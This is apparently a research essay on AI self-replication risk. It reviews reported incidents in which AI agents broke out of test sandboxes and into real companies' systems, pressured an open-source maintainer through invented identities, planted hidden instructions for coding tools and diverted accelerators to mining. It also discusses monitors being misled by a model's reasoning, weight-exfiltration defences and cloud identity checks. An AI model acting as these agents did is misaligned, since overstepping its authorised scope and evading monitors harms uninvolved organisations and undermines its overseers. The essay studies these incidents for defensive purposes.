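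Others think such practice would not stop an attacker this skilled. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes the intrusion as the first publicly known attack that an AI system planned and carried out by itself, and reports that safety experts thought it showed a "critical" level of hacking ability. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators calls it a major warning shot. OpenAI uses the same phrase and writes that agents can now successfully attack "hardened production environments".

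Some of these judgements serve the interests of the companies making them. Elastic wants businesses to buy detection tools. OpenAI looks less careless if its agents were exceptionally skilled, and saying so also promotes its models. The individual weaknesses are therefore more useful evidence than either side's summary.

| What the agents did | Main weakness | What would have closed or contained it |
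|---|---|---|
| Left OpenAI's sandbox | Unknown flaws in a service with internet access | A service that could not pass requests to the internet |
| Took over a base at Modal | A customer's application that required no login | A login and a safer application |
| Entered Hugging Face | Unknown flaws in the handling of datasets | Stronger isolation of the workers |
| Spread to several clusters | One credential with very broad rights | Separate credentials with narrower rights |
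| Kept going for days | Slow response to alerts | Faster escalation and authority to stop the tests |
| Took over an OpenAI server | A published kernel flaw | Prompt patching |

Every weakness in the table has a familiar remedy, which supports the first reading. But installing patches quickly was the main remedy for only one of them, so a company that judged its safety by its patching speed would have missed most of what went wrong.

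The second reading is more convincing about how the agents got in. They found unknown flaws in two companies' systems, including in software that other organisations use, and when OpenAI blocked one route they found another within days. Agents like these would probably have got onto a machine at even a careful company. The first reading is more convincing about what followed. Without the shared credential, the agents would have had to find a separate way into each Hugging Face cluster, which would have given the security team more time and more failed attempts to notice.

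This distinction matters more for replication than it did for stealing test material. An intruder on a single dataset worker can read files there, but it can't run a large model without an accelerator. Separating these workers from machines with accelerators could therefore prevent replication even after a successful break-in. Separation would work less well on a research cluster, where the exposed program and the accelerators are often on the same machine.

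At first, a self-copying model may also be able to do less than the agents in this attack did. About 700 agents took part, and OpenAI was paying for the accelerators that ran them. A first copy on one stolen server could run far fewer agents, so it would make fewer attempts per hour and wait longer for one to succeed by luck. It would also have to put some of its effort into staying hidden, which these agents hardly needed to do while OpenAI kept their runs going.

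OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach comparable ability soon. AISI measured a lag of four to seven months for open-weight models. If that lag applies to OpenAI's unreleased research model, people could download a similar model between November 2026 and February 2027. A person with enough rented accelerators could then run hundreds of such agents, and might lack both OpenAI's ability to stop them and its reasons for doing so.

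## Other AI agents that went beyond their test environments

Hundreds of cooperating agents attacked Hugging Face, which had security staff and working alarms. Three other disclosures describe agents that mostly worked alone, often against weaker targets. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations during hacking tests. Anthropic later found a fourth case. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) covers tests in which agents acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by an Alibaba team, describes an agent that mined cryptocurrency on the team's accelerators during training.

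The agents in these reports tried several things that a replicating model would have to do, such as finding a real machine to enter, opening accounts and raising money. But none of the reports describes an agent copying itself, and Anthropic states that Claude did not try to get its weights out.

### Open routes to the internet

Anthropic's tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions said Claude had no internet access, but it did, because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with Irregular, which built the exercises. The instructions also set no limits on where Claude could look for the text. Unlike OpenAI's agents, which had to exploit previously unknown flaws to leave their sandbox, Claude could connect to the internet directly.

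AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, because it wanted to measure what they could do under the conditions a human attacker would have. It ran seven models 122 times on two simulated networks. According to Out-Law, a legal news service, AISI had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to conclude that the task had no legitimate solution.

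The Alibaba team trained its agent in sandboxes that were supposed to restrict outgoing traffic. *Let It Flow* lists separate network rules for each sandbox as a feature of the team's software, but the agent still connected to an outside address. The paper does not establish whether the rules allowed the connection or the agent got around them.

Outbound controls were therefore missing or inadequate in all three cases. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It then searched its recent internal tests for similar problems. It found several configuration mistakes that models had used, but no case in which a model had broken through one of the company's sandboxes to reach outside systems.

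### Real companies with basic weaknesses

Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions attacking its practice target without finding the hidden text. It then came across a real company with nearly the same name. Within about 45 more actions, it downloaded the email addresses of all the users of that company's web application (433, by its count). It then read users' data and deleted an account. Three other runs of the same exercise attacked the same company. Anthropic also found signs of earlier intruders, which it suspects were other AI agents.

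The comparison shows how quickly a model can get into a poorly protected real application. It doesn't show that real applications are generally weaker, because the builders of the practice target probably meant it to be difficult.

When an unreleased research model's practice target shut down automatically after 24 hours, the model looked for it elsewhere. It scanned roughly 9,000 targets, tried to enter several machines and got into one, which belonged to an unrelated company. It used login details from an exposed page and a flaw in how the application handled database requests. The model then downloaded files and installed a program for controlling the machine remotely. According to Anthropic's timeline, it also broke into cloud accounts. Anthropic doesn't say whether the model could have used those accounts to start new servers, as the Capital One intruder did.

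The largest gap in the Palisade experiment was that it gave each model its target's address. This run provides some evidence on that gap, because the model found a vulnerable machine by itself in no more than about 34 hours. However, it succeeded on only one of the 9,000 targets it scanned, and it was not looking for accelerators. If one in every thousand machines it could enter had a suitable accelerator, a figure invented for illustration, finding one at the same success rate would take nine million scanned targets, or about a thousand runs like this one.

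The fourth case, from January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its practice target unreachable and tried eight times to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software kept it running. It eventually entered an outsider's machine and used a password it found in a file there to become administrator. It also read one person's private information and changed the system's settings to make access easier.

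Anthropic writes that the models in the first three cases used basic techniques and exploited no complex flaws. The weaknesses included poor passwords and interfaces that required no login. Anthropic mentions no published flaw that a software update would have fixed, so faster patching might not have prevented any of these break-ins. Better access rules and configuration would have helped much more.

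The agents at Hugging Face had to find zero-days, which suggests that a better-maintained server forces an AI system to work harder. But we can't tell from these cases how much harder, because they involved different agents, different numbers of agents and different tasks.

### A phone number, a maintainer and a scanner

Claude Mythos 5 had more trouble opening an account on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, than breaking into a company. It planned to publish a malicious package there, expecting its fictional target to install it. Registration required an email address, and the email services it tried required a phone number. It searched online for payment credentials and cryptocurrency to buy a number, but never obtained the money. It eventually found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked.

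About 1,300 of the run's 1,881 actions came between choosing this plan and publishing the package. In AISI's earlier tests of separate replication skills, models had done best at obtaining money and computing power, but on the real internet Mythos 5 could not get enough money to pay for a phone number. One run is little evidence, and the model did find a free alternative, but simple checks on new accounts took up most of its time.

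Once the package was online, 15 real systems installed it in less than an hour. Anthropic believes that all of them belonged to security companies, which routinely run new packages in isolated environments to look for malicious code. One company's scanner leaked login details, which Mythos 5 used to enter that company's live database. The other 14 systems apparently kept the package confined. A system built to handle hostile code can therefore still give an intruder a way in if it holds useful credentials.

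People were the main obstacle in AISI's tests. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It invented several identities to pressure a maintainer, who approves changes, but the maintainer refused. Agents also sent harmful files to real people. One recipient became suspicious and opened the code in an isolated environment.

AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* notes that the actions also included planting hidden instructions for AI coding tools and leaving accounts and materials that later agents could reuse. Later agents did reuse some of these accounts and materials, much as agents at OpenAI had built on what earlier agents left behind.

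AISI reports no successful break-in to an outside system. The agents reached real services and people, and some actions had limited effects in contained circumstances, but AISI found no harm. It warns that several cases were close calls, because the outcome depended on an alert person rather than a technical barrier. The agents never tried to break out of AISI's sandboxes or attack its systems, so the tests provide little evidence of how secure those were.

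### Accelerators used for mining at Alibaba

Unlike the others, the Alibaba agent used computing power for something outside its task. It was already running code on servers with access to accelerators, so it did not have to break in.

The team learned of the problem when Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of violations coming from the training servers. Some alerts were for attempts to reach other parts of the internal network, and others were for traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals in different training runs. The team then compared the alert times with its own records and found that the suspicious traffic matched periods when the agent was running code. It also found in the logs that the agent had started the actions that caused the traffic.

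The agent had diverted accelerators from training to mining. It had also connected an Alibaba server to an outside machine, and this connection could have let someone control the server remotely. Because the connection started from inside, it could get past rules that block incoming traffic. According to *Let It Flow*, none of the agent's tasks included or required these actions.

The team attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, but reports no experiment that tested this explanation. It also does not report how long the mining lasted, how many accelerators it used or who would have received the coins.

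This case is the best evidence in the three disclosures that monitoring can detect misuse of accelerators, even by an AI agent with legitimate access. But the firewall did not end the problem by itself. The violations recurred after the first alerts, and people had to connect them to the agent.

A replicating model might be harder to spot than a miner on the same servers, but its search for another machine could still set off the alerts about internal network access. Those alerts are probably a better guide than the mining alerts to how a firewall would respond to replication.

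### Who noticed the intrusions

The table compares the cases by target, route and detection. The delays for Claude run from the month of the earliest known case to Anthropic's discovery, because Anthropic doesn't give an exact date for each break-in.

| Agent | Real target | Main route | Who noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, early version | An outsider's machine | Password left in a file | Anthropic | About seven months |
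| Opus 4.7 | A company's web application | Basic weaknesses | Anthropic | Up to about four months |
| Mythos 5 | A security company's database | Credentials leaked by a scanner | Anthropic | Up to about four months |
| Research model | A company's web application | Exposed login details and a database flaw | Anthropic | Up to about four months |
| AISI's agents | An open-source project and individuals | Deception | AISI's security team | Up to three days |
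| Alibaba's agent | The team's own servers | Access it already had | Alibaba Cloud's firewall | Not given |

By the end of July, Anthropic had made contact with two of the three organisations in its first disclosure, and neither had noticed the intrusion. These were short intrusions by agents that were not trying to stay, so the delays in discovering them are not dwell times. But if Anthropic had not reviewed its own records, these break-ins might never have appeared in any statistics.

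PyPI's automatic checks removed the malicious package within an hour, but by then Mythos 5 had used it to get the credentials it needed. Responding quickly to one part of an attack may not stop the rest.

AISI's alert came from general network monitoring, which flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The agent had used Tor to get around some of the restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosted the open-source project. AISI stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but the agents had already been active for three days, since 25 July. AISI had no monitor designed to watch the test as it ran and is now adding one.

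Monitoring a model's written reasoning can also backfire. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 run, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated persuaded the monitor too. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. By contrast, the monitor caught the research model only when it could read the model's reasoning, because the actions looked like an ordinary exercise. A server's owner sees only the actions, so the owner wouldn't be misled by a model's reasoning but would have trouble spotting actions that look ordinary.

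Anthropic now uses a separate system that can block an action before it runs, end the task and alert a person. The company says its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents. As with safety filters, though, nobody can force a person who runs an open-weight model to use such a system.

### What the agents were trying to do

All the agents except Alibaba's were trying to complete the exercises their operators had set. In July, Anthropic largely accepted Claude's explanation that it had believed the real systems were part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation as too strong and wrote that the models had reasoned in a biased and reckless way.

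Its main evidence comes from a run by Mythos 5. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each result from the run in isolation, and the copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the run, the model clearly recognised that the systems were real in only about 1% of its actions. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed without checking that it had permission.

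The research model stopped after it recognised a real company's name, but that may have been luck. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model backed down within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. These models therefore seem to stop too unpredictably for that to count as a defence for the servers they reach.

### Incidents that somebody found and published

The rate of such incidents depends heavily on how the tests were set up. AISI found unauthorised actions in about one run in 12, whereas Anthropic's first review found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. This difference is probably mostly because AISI gave every agent internet access, while Anthropic's review covered any run in which Claude might have obtained it. AISI also counted a wider range of behaviour.

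The rate of unauthorised actions also varied by model. Agents took such actions in nine of AISI's 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%), one of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%) and none of the 44 with other models. But some agents used material that others had left online, so the runs were not fully independent.

These figures don't estimate how often AI agents attack strangers in ordinary use, because Anthropic and AISI told their agents to break into something, removed the usual filters and left the internet accessible. The breached servers are also a poor sample of servers in general. An agent that tries thousands of machines will end up getting into a weak one, and the machines that kept it out are not counted as incidents.

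In other ways the published record is probably too small, because it contains only cases that somebody noticed and chose to disclose. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that even Anthropic's deliberate search missed one case at first because it overlooked a batch of affected transcripts. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious. METR has agreed to investigate independently, but for now most of the detail about the Claude incidents comes from Anthropic.

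The European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). They could open in December 2026 or be delayed until January, and could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers such tests, because it exempts research. The investigations could produce a fuller account of what the agents did, but the prospect of a fine might make other developers less willing to publish what they find in their own records.

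## Protecting model weights and checking cloud customers

None of these agents copied its own weights, and Mythos 5, the one that needed money, could not get it. Developers guard the weights of closed models, and cloud companies decide who may rent their machines. Both barriers affect how much replication depends on the security of other people's servers. If the weights of a leading closed model got out, a single server break-in could produce a copy more capable than any open-weight model. An AI system that can rent a machine doesn't need to break into one.

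### RAND's five security levels

The usual standard for protecting weights is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND that draws on interviews with about 30 experts. It lists 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting old flaws to bribing staff, and defines five levels of security by the type of attacker each should stop. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, gives a budget for each type of attacker.

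| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's budget | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 | Regular updates, multi-factor login, commercial security tools |
| 2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of every copy, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Up to $1 million | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying them hard, two independent layers of defence |
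| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Up to $10 million | Separate storage, a hardware limit on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network or specialised sealed hardware, eight independent layers |

An independent security layer should hold even if all the others have failed. RAND calls for more of these layers at higher security levels because the attackers those levels are meant to stop will probably have zero-days that defeat some of them. If an attacker has a one-in-ten chance of getting through each layer, two layers would stop 99% of attempts and four would stop 99.99%, but only if no single weakness, such as a shared password, could defeat several layers at once.

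RAND designed its security levels with human thieves in mind. A model that tried to take its own weights would be more like an insider, because it already runs on the machines that hold them. Level 2 does not cover insiders, so level 3 is the lowest that fits this case. At level 4, RAND also recommends that the developer test whether the isolation still works by running software inside the protected area that keeps trying to copy itself and contact an outside address.

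The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed about levels 4 and 5. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best state hackers. RAND thought level 5 could not yet be achieved in 2024 and suggested that developing the missing tools might take about five years.

### The levels that developers claim

Most leading developers describe their security in their own terms, so outsiders can't easily assign them a RAND level. In 2023, Anthropic promised stricter safeguards, including some against theft of the weights, if its models became capable enough. It activated the stricter tier, ASL-3, in May 2025. ASL-3 is meant to protect against criminal groups and most other attackers, but at the time it excluded the most capable states and sophisticated insiders, which puts it close to RAND's level 3.

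Anthropic has since rewritten its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 in July. According to thezvi's newsletter article *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the ASL-3 measures stay in place and must now cover insiders too. Anthropic names RAND's level 4 in its advice to the whole industry, which is weaker than a promise by one company. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic used to promise a pause if it could not put the required protections in place, but now argues that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them. In the newsletter, thezvi objects that Anthropic should be trying hard to do at least what it thinks everyone should have to do.

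Google DeepMind uses RAND's security levels more directly. Its 2025 safety framework recommends levels 2 to 4 depending on what a model can do, with level 4 for a model that could automate AI research. These levels are also targets, so they don't show what protection is in place.

In April 2025, Dean guessed that OpenAI and Anthropic had been at level 2 in December 2024 and that Google might have been at level 3. His main reason was that around 1,000 employees could work with the weights. He expected the American companies to reach level 3 during 2026. OpenAI's response in 2026 to the Hugging Face attack suggests that protection still varied within a company. OpenAI encrypted the research model behind the attack and restricted access to it only afterward, though RAND lists basic versions of both measures at level 1. OpenAI may already have had weaker versions in place.

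### A limit on what leaves the data centre

A thief can steal a password in a fraction of a second, but the weights of a leading model fill terabytes. The developer can exploit this by limiting how much data may leave the machines that hold them. The delay is simple to work out:

days to remove the weights = size of the weights ÷ data allowed out per day

Suppose the weights take up 2,000 GB and the link out of the data centre carries at most 20 GB a day. Copying them out would take 100 days, even for an intruder who controlled every computer inside and used the whole link. Over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, it would take about four and a half hours. The limit works best when hardware enforces it, for example through a cable that can't carry more, because an intruder can change a software setting.

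RAND proposes much tighter limits. At level 4, the data leaving in a year should not exceed a small share of the weights' size, such as 5%, at which rate a full copy would take 20 years. At level 5, no more than 50 GB a month may leave an isolated network. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

Upload limits are disruptive because a developer that sells access to a model has to send its answers to customers. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, which Ryan Greenblatt wrote in February 2024, argues that this traffic may be small enough to allow a useful limit, since models read far more text than they write and only what they write has to leave the servers. Greenblatt also proposed compressing the answers with a weaker model whose theft would do little harm. Copies of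 it on both sides of the link predict the text, so the link has to carry only what they fail to predict. He gave the idea about a 25% chance of cheaply preventing theft by anyone who could not get past the building's physical security, and about a 60% chance of being a useful line of defence even without a firm guarantee.

In *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) tested the compression. They estimate very roughly that OpenAI sends out a terabyte of text a day and that a leading model takes up about a terabyte. A daily limit on outgoing data just high enough for that traffic would delay a thief by only one day. Compressing the text without changing it raises the delay to five to ten days. Having the model shorten its answers first could raise it to about 20, though that estimate comes from mathematics and coding problems. A limit of 20 GB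 a day is therefore realistic for a research cluster with few outside users but not yet for a busy commercial service.

Thieves can use compression too. Brown (2026) finds that they could shrink the weights 16- to 100-fold with little loss, which would cut the 100 days in the example to between one and six.

However, a thief who used the entire link would be noticed, because every customer would be cut off. If the thief could safely use only a tenth of it, the theft would take ten times as long. Rinberg and colleagues therefore treat the limit as a way to give the security team time. Hugging Face removed its intruders after about 46 hours, and Mandiant reports a median dwell time of 14 days, so a one-day delay is probably too short, while 100 days should be enough for most teams. Anthropic already uses such limits as part of ASL-3.

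Redwood Research notes that even with an upload limit, an intruder could run the model unmonitored on the developer's own machines. That would be less harmful than losing the weights, because the developer could still switch everything off.

### Weights that anyone can download

These measures protect only closed models. RAND notes that guarding individual copies has no value once a model is public. It also counts at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the best of its time.

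Protecting model weights gives defenders a head start over the models anyone can download. Epoch AI and AISI estimate that lead at about four months in general and four to seven months for hacking.

A closed model's head start over open-weight models also limits how long security needs to delay a theft. If a thief starts removing the model's weights on its release day and a comparable open-weight model appears 120 days later, a 100-day delay would leave the thief a 20-day advantage, and a 120-day delay would leave none. A developer's strongest unreleased models are further ahead of open-weight models, so they need protection for longer.

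In the Palisade experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 could install only a weaker Qwen model, which was much less likely to make the next copy. Keeping closed weights private can therefore slow a chain of copies even when every server is easy to break into, but only until open-weight models become as capable.

### Renting instead of breaking in

An AI system with open weights and some money could rent an accelerator like any other customer. The barrier is the identity check, called "know your customer" in banking, that a cloud company makes before opening an account. The check typically requires a name, address, working phone number and means of payment, and sometimes an official document or a photograph of the applicant.

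Black and colleagues, who built RepliBench, found in 2025 that leading models could start machines at a cloud company but struggled with identity checks. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI said that newer models could increasingly complete simplified versions of early replication tasks, such as identity checks. But a simplified check leaves out much of what makes a real one hard, such as a fraud team that can ask further questions.

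Claude Mythos 5 had trouble opening an account with the software registry PyPI, which suggests that real sign-up checks can still delay a model. Many cloud companies ask for more than PyPI does. However, Mythos 5 was not trying to rent a machine, and a single run is weak evidence about what such models can do.

Identity checks also do little to stop people from deliberately launching a replicating system, because those people can rent the first machine under their own names. The checks do help the police find them afterwards.

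### Who has to check a customer's identity

American cloud companies have mostly decided for themselves how much to ask customers about their identity. In January 2021, an executive order required the Commerce Department to write a rule on identifying foreign customers. The department published a draft three years later. It would require American cloud companies and foreign resellers of their services to collect each foreign customer's name, address, email address, phone number, internet addresses and source of payment, and to verify the customer's identity. By the summer of 2025, the department had not issued a final rule.

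Even if it had taken effect, the draft would have left gaps. It would have required companies to verify only foreign customers, so someone who passed as American would have faced a lighter check. A separate duty to report large AI projects applied to training, but a replicating system would only need to run an existing model. That duty was also based partly on a 2023 order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

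Some other countries require more. Since 2022, India has required data centres and cloud companies to keep customers' verified names and contact details, and their reasons for renting, for at least five years. China's Cybersecurity Law has required real-name checks for many online services since 2017. The EU's main cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires companies to verify who registers a web domain but not who rents a server.

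A customer turned away in one country can try a company in another, so the least strict provider with suitable chips matters more than the average one. The Palisade researchers rented machines in four countries for their chain of copies. They were human customers and had no trouble proving who they were, but the copies would be just as spread out if an AI system had rented the machines.

### The 2024 forum exchange

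In 2024, several researchers debated whether anyone could cut off an AI system that pays for its computing. The debate began on an AI safety forum with *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, by Segerie (2024) of the French Centre for AI Safety. "Adaptation" here means overcoming new obstacles, including attempts to shut the system down. Segerie considers payment one of the main variables. If an accelerator costs $1 an hour and a copy can steadily earn more than that, the surplus pays for further copies and the number of copies grows exponentially.

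Segerie expected growth to level off but thought the system would by then be impractical to remove, because people could always download the weights again and copies could lie dormant on private computers. He gave a 60% chance of an irreversible, gradual loss of control if AI systems learned to replicate, adapt fully and hide. He wanted an international treaty to keep such systems from spreading.

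Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, thought the danger of autonomous replication was overrated for any AI short of superintelligence. He argued that a weaker system would operate at the fringes of society, constantly avoiding efforts to shut it down while trying to keep up with developers that had far more computing power. Once it spent large sums, it would also have to deceive the police. Ngo accepted that it would be hard to stop an AI from making money through crime, but thought it would be relatively easy to stop it from paying for computing power.

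Ryan Greenblatt, who had proposed the upload limits, doubted this. Governments would have to control who could buy or rent ordinary servers with eight H100s, which he thought might be difficult. He also worried about an indirect effect, that powerful AI systems outside human control might make a serious government effort to slow AI development 20% less likely to work.

Hjalmar Wijk of METR took a position between the two. He thought shutting down every rogue system would be very hard because so many chips were already in untracked hands and so many sellers asked few questions. He compared such systems to insurgencies and hacker networks, which have survived expensive efforts to eliminate them. But he thought the world could keep rogue systems from getting most of the chip supply, and he did not claim that they could get even 5% of all GPUs. He expected their position to worsen as owners handled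 newer chips more carefully.

### The arguments after two years

Ngo's claim about payment describes what governments could do better than what they have done. The American rule was still a draft more than a year after publication. One participant in the exchange reported renting three servers with eight H100s each without any identity check. Greenblatt and Wijk therefore seem to have been right that servers were easy to rent, at least for human customers.

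However, the concentration of computing power supports Ngo and Wijk's argument. The five largest American owners hold a larger share of the world's AI computing power than they did in early 2024, so a rule that bound only a few companies would now cover more of it. The rest still amounts to millions of chips, and it includes smaller cloud providers that might check their customers less carefully.

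Ngo also thought most people could easily buy computing power, and he expected AI systems to be able to do so well before they could hack at an expert level. In 2026 the order was partly reversed. OpenAI's agents found zero-days in two companies' software, while Mythos 5 got stuck when it needed a phone number. Current models may sometimes find it easier to break into servers than to sign up for computing power, which makes server security more important than was assumed in the exchange.

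This also weakens a reassuring argument from Wijk, who suggested that if an AI system clearly lacked the security skills to avoid an easy shutdown, that would be strong evidence that it could not become a threat as a rogue system. Developers can no longer be as confident that their best models lack those skills.

Ngo's point about keeping up with the leading developers now looks weaker too. A rogue system doesn't have to train its own successor if it can download a better open-weight model every few months. Segerie argued similarly in the exchange that the open-source community would do much of the work of improving such systems. The system would still be some months behind the leading developers, whose models could help defenders during that time.

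The remaining disagreement is mostly about scale. If rogue copies of a 27-billion-parameter model rented just 0.1% of the 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, they would be using at least 12,000 accelerators. At $3 an hour each, these would cost about $860,000 a day, which the copies would have to earn while competing with legitimate companies that sell the same models' work. A business of that size would attract the attention of banks, tax authorities and the police, as Ngo argued. Ten copies would cost only $720 a day, which is easy to overlook. Payment checks are much better at keeping a population of copies small than at preventing one from existing, which fits Wijk's view best.

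Stricter checks on new customers would also make existing accounts more attractive to intruders. An intruder who steals a key from a verified company gains that company's verified status and any permission it has to start accelerators. As renting a machine openly becomes harder, limiting replication depends more on how well ordinary customers protect their keys and servers.
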